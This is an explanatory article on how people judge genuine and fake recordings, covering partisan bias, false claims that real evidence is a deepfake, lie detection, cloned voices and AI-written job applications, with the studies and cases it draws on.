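No comparable experiment has yet established that one American party doubts genuine recordings more than the other when the recordings embarrass both sides equally.

### How different beliefs can produce the same gap

Barari and colleagues interpret their results as motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence to favor what they want to believe. But partisans also start with different beliefs about what politicians are likely to do, and those beliefs can produce the same gap even without motivated reasoning.

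The bribery video has a likelihood ratio of 10, so an opponent who thought there was a 50% chance that the bribe happened is 91% sure after seeing it. A supporter who thought there was a 5% chance goes from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 10 to 19, and is 34% sure. If each has to choose between "real" and "fake", the opponent will say "real" and the supporter "fake", even though both gave the video the same weight and neither was influenced by what they wanted to be true.

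A model in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) shows what a motive would add. A motivated person reasons as if they had received an extra piece of evidence in favor of what they want to believe. In terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

A motive factor of 1 is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian reasoning, while a factor below 1 makes an unwelcome claim seem less likely. If a supporter has a 50% prior and a motive factor of 1/19, the posterior odds are 10 to 19, or 34%. The supporter with a 5% prior and no motive reached the same probability, so researchers cannot tell from a single answer which process produced it.

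Further evidence can separate them. The table shows how sure each viewer would be after one, two and three independent videos of the bribe, if the motive affected how the viewer judged each video.

| Viewer | One video | Two videos | Three videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% prior, no motive | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5% prior, no motive | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% prior, motive factor of 1/19 | 34% | 22% | 13% |

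Viewers who differ only in their priors end up agreeing. The motivated viewer becomes less convinced with each video, because the motive outweighs the evidence every time. A weaker motive, with a factor between 1/10 and 1, would slow agreement without preventing it. Most experiments ask for only one judgment per recording, so they cannot distinguish viewers with different priors from motivated ones.

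Partisans may also have reason to give different evidential weight to the same kind of recording. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran a deepfake detector on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. It flagged 9.2% of the election images shared by right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those shared by left-leaning accounts. Most of the flagged images were harmless or not political.

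If one side's incriminating fakes were more common by the same factor of about 2.4, a likelihood ratio of 10 would fall to about 4.2. Someone with a 50% prior would then end at 81% instead of 91%. This justifies slightly more caution about that side's material, but not rejecting it.

### Experiments that separate motive from belief

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) designed a test for motivated reasoning that works even when people start with different beliefs. Participants first gave their median estimate for a factual question, a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their estimate, and judged whether its source was truthful.

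Suppose that a truthful source always says correctly whether the answer is higher or lower than a participant's median estimate, and an untruthful source always says the opposite. The participant thinks the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower, so they should expect either source to say "higher" half the time. The message therefore should not change anyone's opinion of the source, whatever their politics. Thaler nevertheless found evidence of politically motivated judgments on topics including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. The method relies on people reporting their true median, and it tests trust in short factual messages, not recordings.

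Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, randomly assigned American participants to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, so members of the two teams should have known about the same amount about each country on average. Participants took a fake personality test that supposedly determined their team, then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true (Association for Psychological Science, *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*).

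In two experiments with 1,411 people, participants had a lower threshold for accepting statements that flattered their own team than for statements that flattered the other team. Since the teams did not differ in prior knowledge, this is good evidence that group identity alone can shift the threshold, even when people acquired that identity minutes earlier.

The experiments cannot show how much of the gap between Democrats and Republicans comes from identity, because real partisans have followed different news for years and the experiments were designed to remove that difference. Party loyalty may also be a much stronger motive than membership of an invented team, so the effect could be larger in politics. But it could also be smaller, because participants had little reason to care whether they were right about Spain, and people may be more careful when a mistake matters to them.

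There are two further reasons for caution. First, a participant who believed the personality test might have reasoned that Spain shared their good qualities, which would be a mistaken belief rather than a wish. Second, the statements were written trivia, whereas rejecting a recording usually also requires believing that someone forged it, and partisans may find that easier to believe of their opponents than of their own side.

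*Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation* (Gawronski, Ng and Luke, 2023) used four experiments with 2,423 people to study the lower threshold that people apply to claims that fit their ideology. Gawronski told PsyPost that the difference seemed to come from overconfidence and from people failing to recognize the limits of their knowledge. This explanation doesn't require people to want a claim to be true or to have different information.

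Overconfidence can have a large effect in the bribery example. Suppose the supporter's knowledge of the politician justifies a 20% prior that the bribe happened, but the supporter is too sure of the politician and starts at 5%. After watching the same video, the supporter would be 34% confident that the bribe happened instead of 71%, and would call a probably genuine video fake because the prior was too extreme.

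Careful thinking does not necessarily reduce partisan bias. Schwalbe and colleagues tested participants' cognitive reflection, the tendency to question an intuitive but wrong answer. The gap in criterion between convenient and inconvenient headlines was about 0.81 for high scorers and 0.60 for low scorers. The researchers see this as support for the idea that people use their reasoning skills to defend their side. It could also mean that reflective people compare each headline more thoroughly with what they already believe. The strongest predictor of partisan bias in the study was the belief that one's own side is more objective than the other.

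Even if different priors explained the whole gap, partisans' trust would still be badly calibrated, because two people who put the chance of the same bribe at 50% and 5% cannot both match how often such politicians take bribes. Asking people to estimate that chance before they watch a recording would at least show whether they disagree about the politician or about the video.

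## When public figures say genuine evidence is fake

Partisans often doubt an unwelcome recording without prompting, and the person it embarrasses can encourage them by calling it fake. In 2019 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a person gains by falsely calling a genuine recording fake. The denial becomes plausible once people know that convincing deepfakes exist. Defendants can use the same tactic in court, and *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that it may help them even if it doesn't persuade the judges.

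In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) propose two ways that falsely calling evidence fake might work. It might raise uncertainty about what is real. When reporters asked about pictures of police violence in Catalonia in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, replied that he had seen fake photos and called for patience. It could also rally supporters against opponents. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, accused his enemies of releasing "phony" tapes of him to disrupt a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts had confirmed that recordings of him making derogatory remarks were real.

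A denial is usually weak evidence of innocence, because guilty politicians also have reason to deny. In the bribery example, a viewer with a 50% prior is 91% sure of the bribe after watching the video. Suppose every innocent politician would call such a video fake. If 80% of guilty ones would do the same, a denial should lower the viewer's confidence only to 89%. If only 20% of guilty ones would, it should lower it to 67%. A denial should therefore reduce confidence somewhat, but by less as more guilty politicians learn to blame AI.

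### American experiments on fake-news and deepfake claims

Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched real incidents in which one of four politicians had made arguably offensive remarks. Two were Democrats (Jesse Jackson and John Murtha) and two were Republicans (Todd Akin and Tim James), and none was in office or running for it. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented response in which he called the story false or the video a deepfake. Participants rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

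False claims of misinformation worked well against written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the incident and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a claim of misinformation. The table shows the percentages who were opposed, neutral and supportive after reading written reports. It covers the three experiments for which Schiff and colleagues published full breakdowns by party, which are added together here.

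| Experiment | No response | Claim that raises uncertainty | Claim that blames opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 44 / 32 / 24 | 32 / 40 / 28 | 34 / 40 / 26 |
| November 2022, first sample | 58 / 29 / 13 | 49 / 33 / 18 | 49 / 34 / 17 |
| November 2022, second sample | 49 / 29 / 22 | 36 / 38 / 25 | 34 / 38 / 28 |

Opposition fell by 9 to 16 percentage points. In the first and third experiments, most of that drop was matched by a rise in neutral answers, with a smaller rise in support. Moving people from opposition to neutrality may be enough for a politician to survive a scandal.

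The claims also worked across party lines. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. Raising uncertainty was no more effective with independents than with the politician's own party, although the researchers had expected independents to be the most receptive.

Most of the claims failed against video. In February 2021, neither raising uncertainty nor blaming opponents increased support. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022, raising uncertainty failed again, but blaming opponents increased support by 0.14 standard deviations. The increase was larger against written reports, at 0.21, but the difference was not statistically significant.

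Between the two dates, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. The second sample was also collected just after the midterm elections, which may have strengthened party loyalties. In that sample, 96% of participants passed both attention checks, compared with 44% in the first. Attention probably does not explain the new result, because the 2021 results were similar among the people who passed the checks. In May 2024 the researchers warned in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* that such claims might become more persuasive as awareness of deepfakes grows.

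The wording of the responses may explain part of the difference between text and video. A politician responding to a written report only had to say the story was untrue, while one responding to a video had to say it was a deepfake, which implies that someone made the effort to fabricate it.

It is less clear whether the claims made people disbelieve the incidents. Three of the experiments found no significant effect on belief, but the question in those was whether participants believed "the story about the politician", which could have meant either the original report or the politician's version. In the last experiment, the question was whether the politician had said the words. When the politician gave no response, 44% of participants believed so, compared with 36% after a claim that raised uncertainty and 35% after one that blamed opponents. The claims may also have worked in other ways,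 for instance by making the politician look willing to stand up to the media.

Participants who lost belief were not necessarily gullible. The researchers had removed most signs of which news organisation reported the incident, so participants had little to weigh against the politician's word. Voters who see several newspapers report the same remark have much better reason to ignore a denial.

When a public figure claimed once that genuine evidence was fake, this did not lower people's general trust in the media compared with saying nothing. Trust was already low, as 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups said they trusted the media. The experiments could not test the effect of years of such claims.

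One of the five experiments, from October 2021, compared three responses to a written report: a claim that raised uncertainty, a simple denial and an apology. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the claim than after the apology. Support after the simple denial fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either, so it remains unclear whether mentioning misinformation adds anything to the kind of denial politicians used long before deepfakes existed. Trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the claim than after the apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the news report was right.

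### A German experiment with unfamiliar videos

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger effect for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician, either a Republican from Texas or a Democrat from Connecticut, slurring their words. Participants were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake, using the approach that raises uncertainty. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

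| | After a deepfake claim | After an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, Republican | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Leadership ability, Democrat | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, Republican | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, Democrat | 4.1 | 3.3 |

A rating of 4 for manipulation meant "undecided". Even after the Republican apologised for the video, participants were on average unsure whether it was authentic, though an innocent person would have had little reason to apologise. The deepfake claim made participants more suspicious, but the average rating moved clearly into the "manipulated" half of the scale only for the Republican's clip.

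Disbelief in the video accounts for little of the politicians' gain. The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points overall. It also raised belief in manipulation by 0.94 points, and each point of that belief was associated with a 0.22-point higher leadership rating. Disbelief therefore accounts for about 0.20 points (0.94 × 0.22), or a sixth of the total. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers did not randomly assign belief in manipulation, and people who thought well of the politician may have been more willing to call the video fake.

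The rest of the gain may come largely from the apology. A politician who apologises concedes the misconduct, which can lower their ratings even among people who were unsure about the video. The experiment had no group that saw no response, so it cannot separate any benefit of lying from the penalty for apologising. The American experiments with video always used silence as the comparison.

But apologies cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap in the German experiment was about one standard deviation, ten times the gap between a misinformation claim and an apology in the American experiment with written reports. Admitting to being drunk at work may do more damage than apologising for an offensive remark, especially when people are judging competence. Leadership ratings may also be easier to change than willingness to vote for someone or give them money, which the American experiments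 measured.

Grohmann and colleagues offer another explanation. Half the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to find information more credible when they have seen it before. The German participants were less likely to have seen the clips or to know the politicians. A deepfake claim is also more plausible when a video shows slurred speech than when it shows an ordinary remark, because an editor can create slurring by slowing a recording down, as someone did with footage of the American politician Nancy Pelosi in 2019.

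The date of each experiment may also matter, because by early 2024 AI tools had become widely available and the news had covered deepfakes from the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether deepfake claims had become more effective over time.

Although the sample was small, chance alone is unlikely to explain the large effect, because the published margin of error puts the gain between about 0.9 and 1.6 points. The sample's makeup is a bigger problem than its size, since most participants were students, their average age was 30, and none could vote for either politician. A politician's own voters may have stronger loyalties and know more about the scandal, which could make a denial more or less effective.

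Trust in the media did not differ significantly between the two groups. The American experiment that also compared a claim with an apology found lower trust after the claim, but the difference was so small that it could go undetected in a sample of 182. People who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media slightly less, but this may be because distrustful people are quicker to suspect manipulation.

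*It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) reports a Dutch experiment in which participants watched a video of a genuine political speech about the European Union's Green Deal, a programme of climate policies. Some then saw a bogus fact-check that called it either misinformation or a deepfake. Both accusations made the speech less credible, but neither changed participants' views on the policies. The loss of credibility lasted at least three days among the 788 people who took part in the second round, and the accusation also reduced credibility when participants first saw it three days after the speech.

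The Dutch participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder charge of misinformation. This fits the American finding that claiming a video is a deepfake is less persuasive than claiming a written story is false. But the accusation came from what looked like a fact-checker, which people may trust more than a politician with something to hide. The experiment therefore shows that false accusations can discredit genuine video, but it doesn't show that the person in the video can do this equally well.

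### Reactions to false AI claims in Sudan

Outside experiments, a denial can be rejected by almost everyone. In July 2023, three months into Sudan's civil war, a leaked recording circulated of the politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men sharing contentious views on the 2018 revolution and on political leaders. Ardol replied with a joint statement that opponents had made the recording with AI. He argued that the men's voices were publicly available and that anyone could now imitate them. His response combined an appeal to uncertainty with an attack on his opponents. Investigations later showed that the recording was authentic.

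*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* analysed 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement on X. Of these, 91.4% distrusted the statement, 2.9% expressed uncertainty and 1.9% accepted it. The most common reason for distrust, at 35% of the reasons recorded, was that AI could not have produced the recording. One commenter pointed to two voices overlapping, and others to inside jokes and local slang. Some commenters cited Ardol's reputation or told him to stand by his words. A few thought he was too unimportant for anyone to fake a recording of him.

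The reaction to an actual fabrication suggests that Sudanese users were worse at recognizing AI than those comments might imply. In March 2024 the Israeli presenter Jonny Gould posted an AI-generated recording that appeared to show Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, planning an attack on civilians. Of 106 top comments, 82.1% distrusted the post and 9.4% trusted it. Signs of AI made up only 10.3% of the reasons for distrust, while suspicion of Gould made up 37%. Another 16.4% of the reasons came from people who accepted the recording and disputed only what Gould said about it. Many commenters therefore distrusted the post without noticing that the recording was fake, and might have believed it if it had come from a source they liked.

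Comments are poor evidence of what the wider public believes. People who comment may be more political or outspoken than those who read in silence, and X's algorithm influences who sees a post. Choosing the most-liked comments favors popular opinions, so a minority that believed Ardol could barely appear in the sample. Nobody asked the commenters whether they thought the recording was genuine, so the study had to infer their beliefs from remarks that were often about something else. It also counted comments as distrustful if they doubted either the recording or the story around it.

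The figures also cannot show whether Ardol gained anything from his denial, because they don't include what people would have thought if he had stayed silent. The denial could have helped him by making a few of his own supporters doubt the evidence, even if almost everyone else laughed at the statement.

Claims of fakery can also come from enemies of the person in a recording. Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army claimed that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the rival paramilitary leader known as Hemedti, was dead and that later recordings of him were fake. In 2023 Rest of World, a news site, reported that a forensic analysis had found one audio message from him very likely authentic. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he had died, and only 52.6% believed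 the video was real.

The contrast with Ardol suggests that an audience's wishes matter a lot. Many Sudanese hoped that Hemedti was dead, as punishment or because his death might end the war, while few of Ardol's commenters seemed to want to excuse him. But the two numbers come from different kinds of evidence, and the Hemedti survey does not show how many people would have doubted the video without the rumour.

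### Political denials in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent example comes from the United States. On 2 September 2025 reporters asked President Trump about a viral video that showed someone throwing an object out of an upper window of the White House. He replied that it was probably AI, although the White House had already implied that the footage was real, as Bennett (2025) reported in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*

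The footage was trivial, but Trump went on to recommend the tactic, telling reporters that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI". Kellman's *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so* (2025), an Associated Press article on politicians who use AI as an excuse, centres on this remark. Someone who took the remark seriously should give his later claims about AI less weight, because he had said he might make them whether or not they were true. No experiment has tested whether voters reason this way. Grohmann and colleagues also ask whether repeated claims eventually stop working or even count against the politician.

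On the same day, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, questioned the authenticity of a US government video, according to the version of the article in Sentinel Colorado. The US government said the video showed an American strike on a boat. Unlike the politicians in the experiments, Ñáñez had no personal scandal to escape, but he could benefit if his audience doubted a rival government's account of its own actions.

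A vague accusation can cast doubt on many recordings at once. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated imagery and false narratives about the unrest. He did not say which images he meant, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that relies on a report by the news agency AFP. Some of the images may well have been fake, so this is not an established case of the liar's dividend. But nobody can check a claim that names no image, and people who dislike a genuine recording of the riots can assume it is covered by the claim.

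Other disputes remain unresolved even after experts examine the evidence. In 2026 a social media post quoted an audio recording in which Jeremy Moss, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, supposedly said the main purpose of his campaign was to help Israel. Moss, who is Jewish, said someone had manipulated or fabricated the clip and that it relied on offensive stereotypes about divided loyalty. Forensic specialists who examined it for The Washington Post found no sign of AI or manipulation, but could not establish who recorded it.

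That finding makes the clip somewhat more likely to be genuine, but how much more depends on how often such specialists miss a good fake. It does not show that Moss was lying. If the clip is fake, his denial is true but sounds exactly like a guilty politician's. Schiff and colleagues point out that, because deepfake claims against video are weak, a politician who truthfully calls a video fake may find it just as hard to convince anyone as one who is lying.

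## Trust in testimony, voices and written statements

When specialists cannot establish where a recording came from, as with the clip of Jeremy Moss, listeners have to decide whose word to believe. People are bad at this. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from true statements without training or special aids. On average, they were right 54% of the time, recognizing 47% of the lies and accepting 61% of the true statements.

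With lies as the signal, these rates give a d′ of about 0.20 and a criterion of about +0.18, a slight lean toward believing the speaker. People did better than that even against the hardest image generator in Tan and colleagues' test. When a listener decides that someone sounds honest, the odds that the statement is true rise by a factor of about 1.15 (0.61 ÷ 0.53). A listener who started out giving the statement a 50% chance of being true should move to only about 54%.

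People's confidence in their judgments about whether someone is lying has little relation to their accuracy. In *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) found an average correlation of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy across 18 samples, not significantly different from zero. People who felt more confident were more likely to judge statements truthful, whether or not the statements were truthful.

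People may struggle to detect lies partly because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few reliable ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations and found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). An honest witness who seems unsure or muddled may therefore lose credibility. According to *Accuracy of deception judgments*, people also look deceptive when they badly want to be believed, which is a problem for anyone falsely accused. People judge lies more accurately when they can hear the speaker than when they can only see them. Similarly, Groh and colleagues found that hearing a politician's voice helped people spot fabricated speeches.

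### The truth default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine developed the idea of a truth default into a theory that people normally do not consider whether a statement might be a lie. Bond and DePaulo's results fit this theory. If half the statements are lies, their figures imply that people call about 57% of all statements true. People also tend to think the people they are talking to are honest.

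The 54% figure applies only when half the statements are lies. If a share p are lies and people's error rates stay the same, their accuracy is

0.47p + 0.61(1 − p)

If 10% of statements were lies, people would judge about 60% of statements correctly, compared with 90% for someone who believed everything. Researchers call the gap between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies the veracity effect. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data in light of Levine's theory, including the consequences of experimenters usually making half the statements lies.

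The evidence that people accept statements automatically is weaker than the evidence that they lean toward believing them. Someone who considers whether a speaker is lying and decides against it gives the same answer as someone who never considers it, so a high share of "true" answers cannot show that acceptance is automatic. A 57% share of "true" answers is also modest for a default. Supporters can reply that laboratory tasks understate the default because they tell people to look for lies, but then those tasks cannot show how people behave without that instruction.

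Another criticism is that the 54% figure may understate how much deception people notice. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out that wrongly calling someone a liar can damage the accuser's reputation, so people may keep some suspicions to themselves. They also cite indirect measures suggesting that people may register deception without reporting it. However, a suspicion that never affects a decision gives little protection.

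### Reputation, cross-checking and recordings

Lying takes no equipment and little time, so difficulty has never deterred liars as it once deterred forgers of film. The main deterrent is the risk of exposure. Rini (2020) points out in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that anyone who tells others something implies that they mean it and know what they are talking about. People who repeatedly fail on either count get a reputation as liars or fools, which gives even ill-intentioned speakers a reason to be accurate.

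Listeners can also compare witnesses. As with recordings, several independent reports are much stronger evidence than one, but witnesses who agreed on a story beforehand add little to a single account.

Rini argues that recordings provide a further check, which she calls an "epistemic backstop", partly because people can use them to correct false statements after the fact. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, and she released a recording from her phone. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public did not believe him, and he soon resigned.

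The other part is deterrence. People speak more carefully when someone might have recorded the event they are describing. Rini considers this the more important effect. After President Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he had tapes of their conversations, then admitted that he had none. Comey must have known that Richard Nixon had secretly recorded conversations in the same office, so in Rini's view he had a strong reason to describe his meetings with Trump truthfully.

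Deepfakes weaken both checks, even if they fool few people. Rini expects a series of "backstop crises", in which someone plausibly dismisses an important recording as fake. Whether or not the public accepts the denial, people learn that they can challenge any recording, and speakers worry less that one will expose them. Suppose a lie would bring a speaker $1,000 if people believed it and cost $9,000 if a recording exposed it. At a 10% risk of exposure, the speaker gains nothing on average. If the speaker can convince people that half of those recordings are fake, the risk falls to 5% and the lie brings an average gain of $500.

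Rini's deeper claim is that if viewers had to rely on the honesty and skill of whoever made a recording, it would become one more piece of testimony and could no longer act as an independent check on the rest. Paintings already depend on the painter in this way, much as testimony depends on the witness. Rini once saw a painting of a Greek temple in Sicily that conflicted with her memory of the place, and a photograph confirmed that the painter had rearranged the view.

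Photoshop made photographs easy to alter long ago without causing such a collapse, which Rini attributes to people's ability to check doubtful photographs against video. In 2016 a reporter said that Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed her arm. The campaign replied that no camera had captured it, but journalists then found two videos from different angles. The videos settled the dispute because nobody thought the journalists could have faked both so quickly. Machine learning removes that assurance and also lets people flood the public with conflicting videos.

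### Habgood-Coote's reply

Habgood-Coote holds that trust in recordings has always rested on social norms, and compares cameras to other instruments. People who read a thermometer depend on those who designed, calibrated and maintained it, even if they never think about them. People who watch a video likewise depend on a whole community of people who film, edit and publish. On this view, deceptive deepfakes make recordings less reliable, as misleading cuts already did, but do not turn them into a different kind of evidence.

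The history of press photography supports this view. In 1884 the writer Stephen Horgan said that newspapers altered all photographs to some degree before printing them, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "Everybody 'fakes'". Trust grew as news photographers changed how they worked, built a professional identity around accuracy and began to use "faker" as an insult, and this did not require a technical method of detecting fakes.

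Habgood-Coote also questions whether testimony needs an independent backstop. People can check one witness's testimony against another's. A recording that counted as testimony would still be useful, as long as its errors were independent of the witnesses'.

### How the two arguments hold up

Rini warned that within a few years people might have little reason to trust what strangers tell them. The evidence on denials does not show trust collapsing that far. In the American experiments, most claims that a video was a deepfake failed, and in Sudan almost all the top commenters rejected Mubarak Ardol's claim that AI had produced his leaked recording. The German experiment is more worrying, but its participants did not know the politicians.

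Those results bear only on whether recordings can still correct a false statement. The researchers measured what audiences believed, not whether speakers lied more often because they thought they could dismiss a recording, so Rini's main claim, about deterrence, is still untested. President Trump has said he might blame AI if something really bad happened, so at least one speaker has considered the excuse in advance.

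Habgood-Coote's history is good evidence against the view that photographs used to be reliable by nature, but it is less reassuring about what happens next. News photographers, unlike anonymous accounts, worked for known employers and could lose their standing. The change in newspapers also took decades. Habgood-Coote, like Atencia-Linares and Artiga, stressed that convincing deepfakes were hard to make, which is no longer true.

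If recordings become less trusted, how much anyone loses will depend largely on what other evidence exists, and the people whose unsupported word carries the least weight will lose the most. A speech before 500 people leaves plenty of witnesses whose accounts can be compared. Without the recording, the reporter who accused Fukuda would have had only her word against a powerful official's. Rini notes that video has also helped marginalized people confront a disbelieving public, as smartphone footage of police violence against Black Americans did.

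### Cloned voices

Listeners can identify a speaker by voice, which matters most on the telephone. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A magician had made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, a service that offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month.

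Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the same service to clone the voices of 220 people, then asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same person, without mentioning AI. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a similar test with 1,290 listeners, 100 public figures and a newer commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3. The table shows how often listeners who heard a genuine recording thought a second voice belonged to the same person.

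| Second voice | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| The same person | 100% | 69% |
| An AI clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| A different person with a similar voice or background | 11% | 26% |

In Tang and Groh's test, the clones came much closer to the real person than to another human speaker. When a listener recognizes a voice as a particular person's, the odds that it is that person rise by a factor of about 2.7 if the alternative is a human impostor of similar background, but only about 1.2 if the alternative is a clone. Recognizing a voice therefore still gives some protection against human impersonators, but very little against cloning software.

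Tang and Groh's figures may be lower for reasons other than worse clones. Listeners also failed to match two genuine recordings of the same speaker 31% of the time, perhaps because the recordings came from different interviews and podcasts. In 78% of the judgments, the listener had not correctly named the speaker. Familiarity helps people recognize that two genuine recordings are of the same person, but it is unclear whether it would make a parent more likely to reject a clone of their child's voice or to accept it. The sample also depends heavily on a few people, since the ten most active listeners made 30% of the judgments.

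Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 listeners whether individual clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly judged 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. When a listener judges a voice to be real, the odds that it is real go up by a factor of about 1.7. Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge. The clips averaged about five seconds, compared with 40 seconds for the fake Biden call, so people might do better with a longer message. But these listeners knew to expect fakes, and people answering the phone usually don't.

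*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that voice clones can sound as real as human voices, but not more real. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that people sometimes judge AI faces to be human more often than real faces. Listeners rated AI voices as more dominant than human ones, and some as more trustworthy. The researchers removed breaths and chose recordings without hesitations, which made the comparison fair but may also have removed clues listeners normally use.

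Hesitations are an unreliable clue to whether a caller is human, because a forger can write them into the script. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) put the same "uhs", pauses and repetitions into scam-call scripts for human speakers and AI voices. Participants relied heavily on such features, along with emotion and rhythm, and got only 37.5% of the clips right, often with moderate or high confidence. The accuracy figure is weak evidence, since only 22 people took part and the clips came from two human speakers and two stock AI voices. The human speakers may also have sounded artificial because they were reading a script aloud.

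Practice may not make people better at recognizing AI voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices without helping them tell those voices from human ones. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that unaided listeners are unreliable, and notes that audio quality and advance warning affect their accuracy.

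### Tailored letters before and after language models

Written statements offer no voice or face to judge, and transcripts alone did little to help people spot fabricated political speeches in Groh and colleagues' test. Readers of personal writing have often relied instead on how much effort a text seems to have taken. A letter that answers a particular job advertisement in detail suggests that the applicant read the advertisement carefully, and such care used to take time.

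In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much that clue was worth and how its value changed. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024 on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs. Each application contained a price and a short cover letter. Employers on the site receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so they have little time to look beyond what applicants send.

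Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each letter from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely it fitted the job. They removed the points for tailoring if the worker had copied nearly the whole letter from another application. They also estimated effort from how long a worker took to apply after opening the advertisement, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT appeared.

The value of a letter in money was calculated as the amount a worker would have to cut their price to gain the same advantage. In the table's last column, the figures for scores and prices cover jobs posted after 26 March 2024, and the price figures include only applications that employers probably considered.

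| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut equivalent to one extra point | about $9.20 | about $3.30 |
| Price cut equivalent to a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result per extra point, among hired workers | 1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

Employers therefore valued a strong letter 42% less than before, even after allowing for the wider spread of scores. Letters still differed, but the differences no longer showed who would do good work. Letters written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, and those that took longer tended to score lower. A worker's effort still predicted a five-star result, but employers could not see how long anyone had spent and could no longer judge it from the letter.

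The last two rows of the table suggest that employers' trust fell by less than the evidence justified. Employers were still paying for tailoring when it no longer predicted results. This conclusion is tentative because the later sample of hired workers was fairly small, so tailoring may still have predicted results weakly. Employers also chose whom to hire, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

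The average job also attracted more applications after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 63 instead of 29, and more of them came from newcomers. Still, the timing points to AI. Before the release, a letter three points better raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40% among applications that employers considered. That advantage then began to shrink, and fell to about 10% after the site introduced its writing tool in April 2023.

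### Who gets hired when letters carry no information

Galdin and Silbert could not observe workers' ability, so they estimated it from prices and effort before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market with cover letters that gave employers no information. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, than in the market before ChatGPT.

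These results come from a model, not counts of actual hires. Letters kept some influence after ChatGPT's release, so the simulation shows an extreme case. It also leaves out other effects of AI, such as making weaker programmers more productive.

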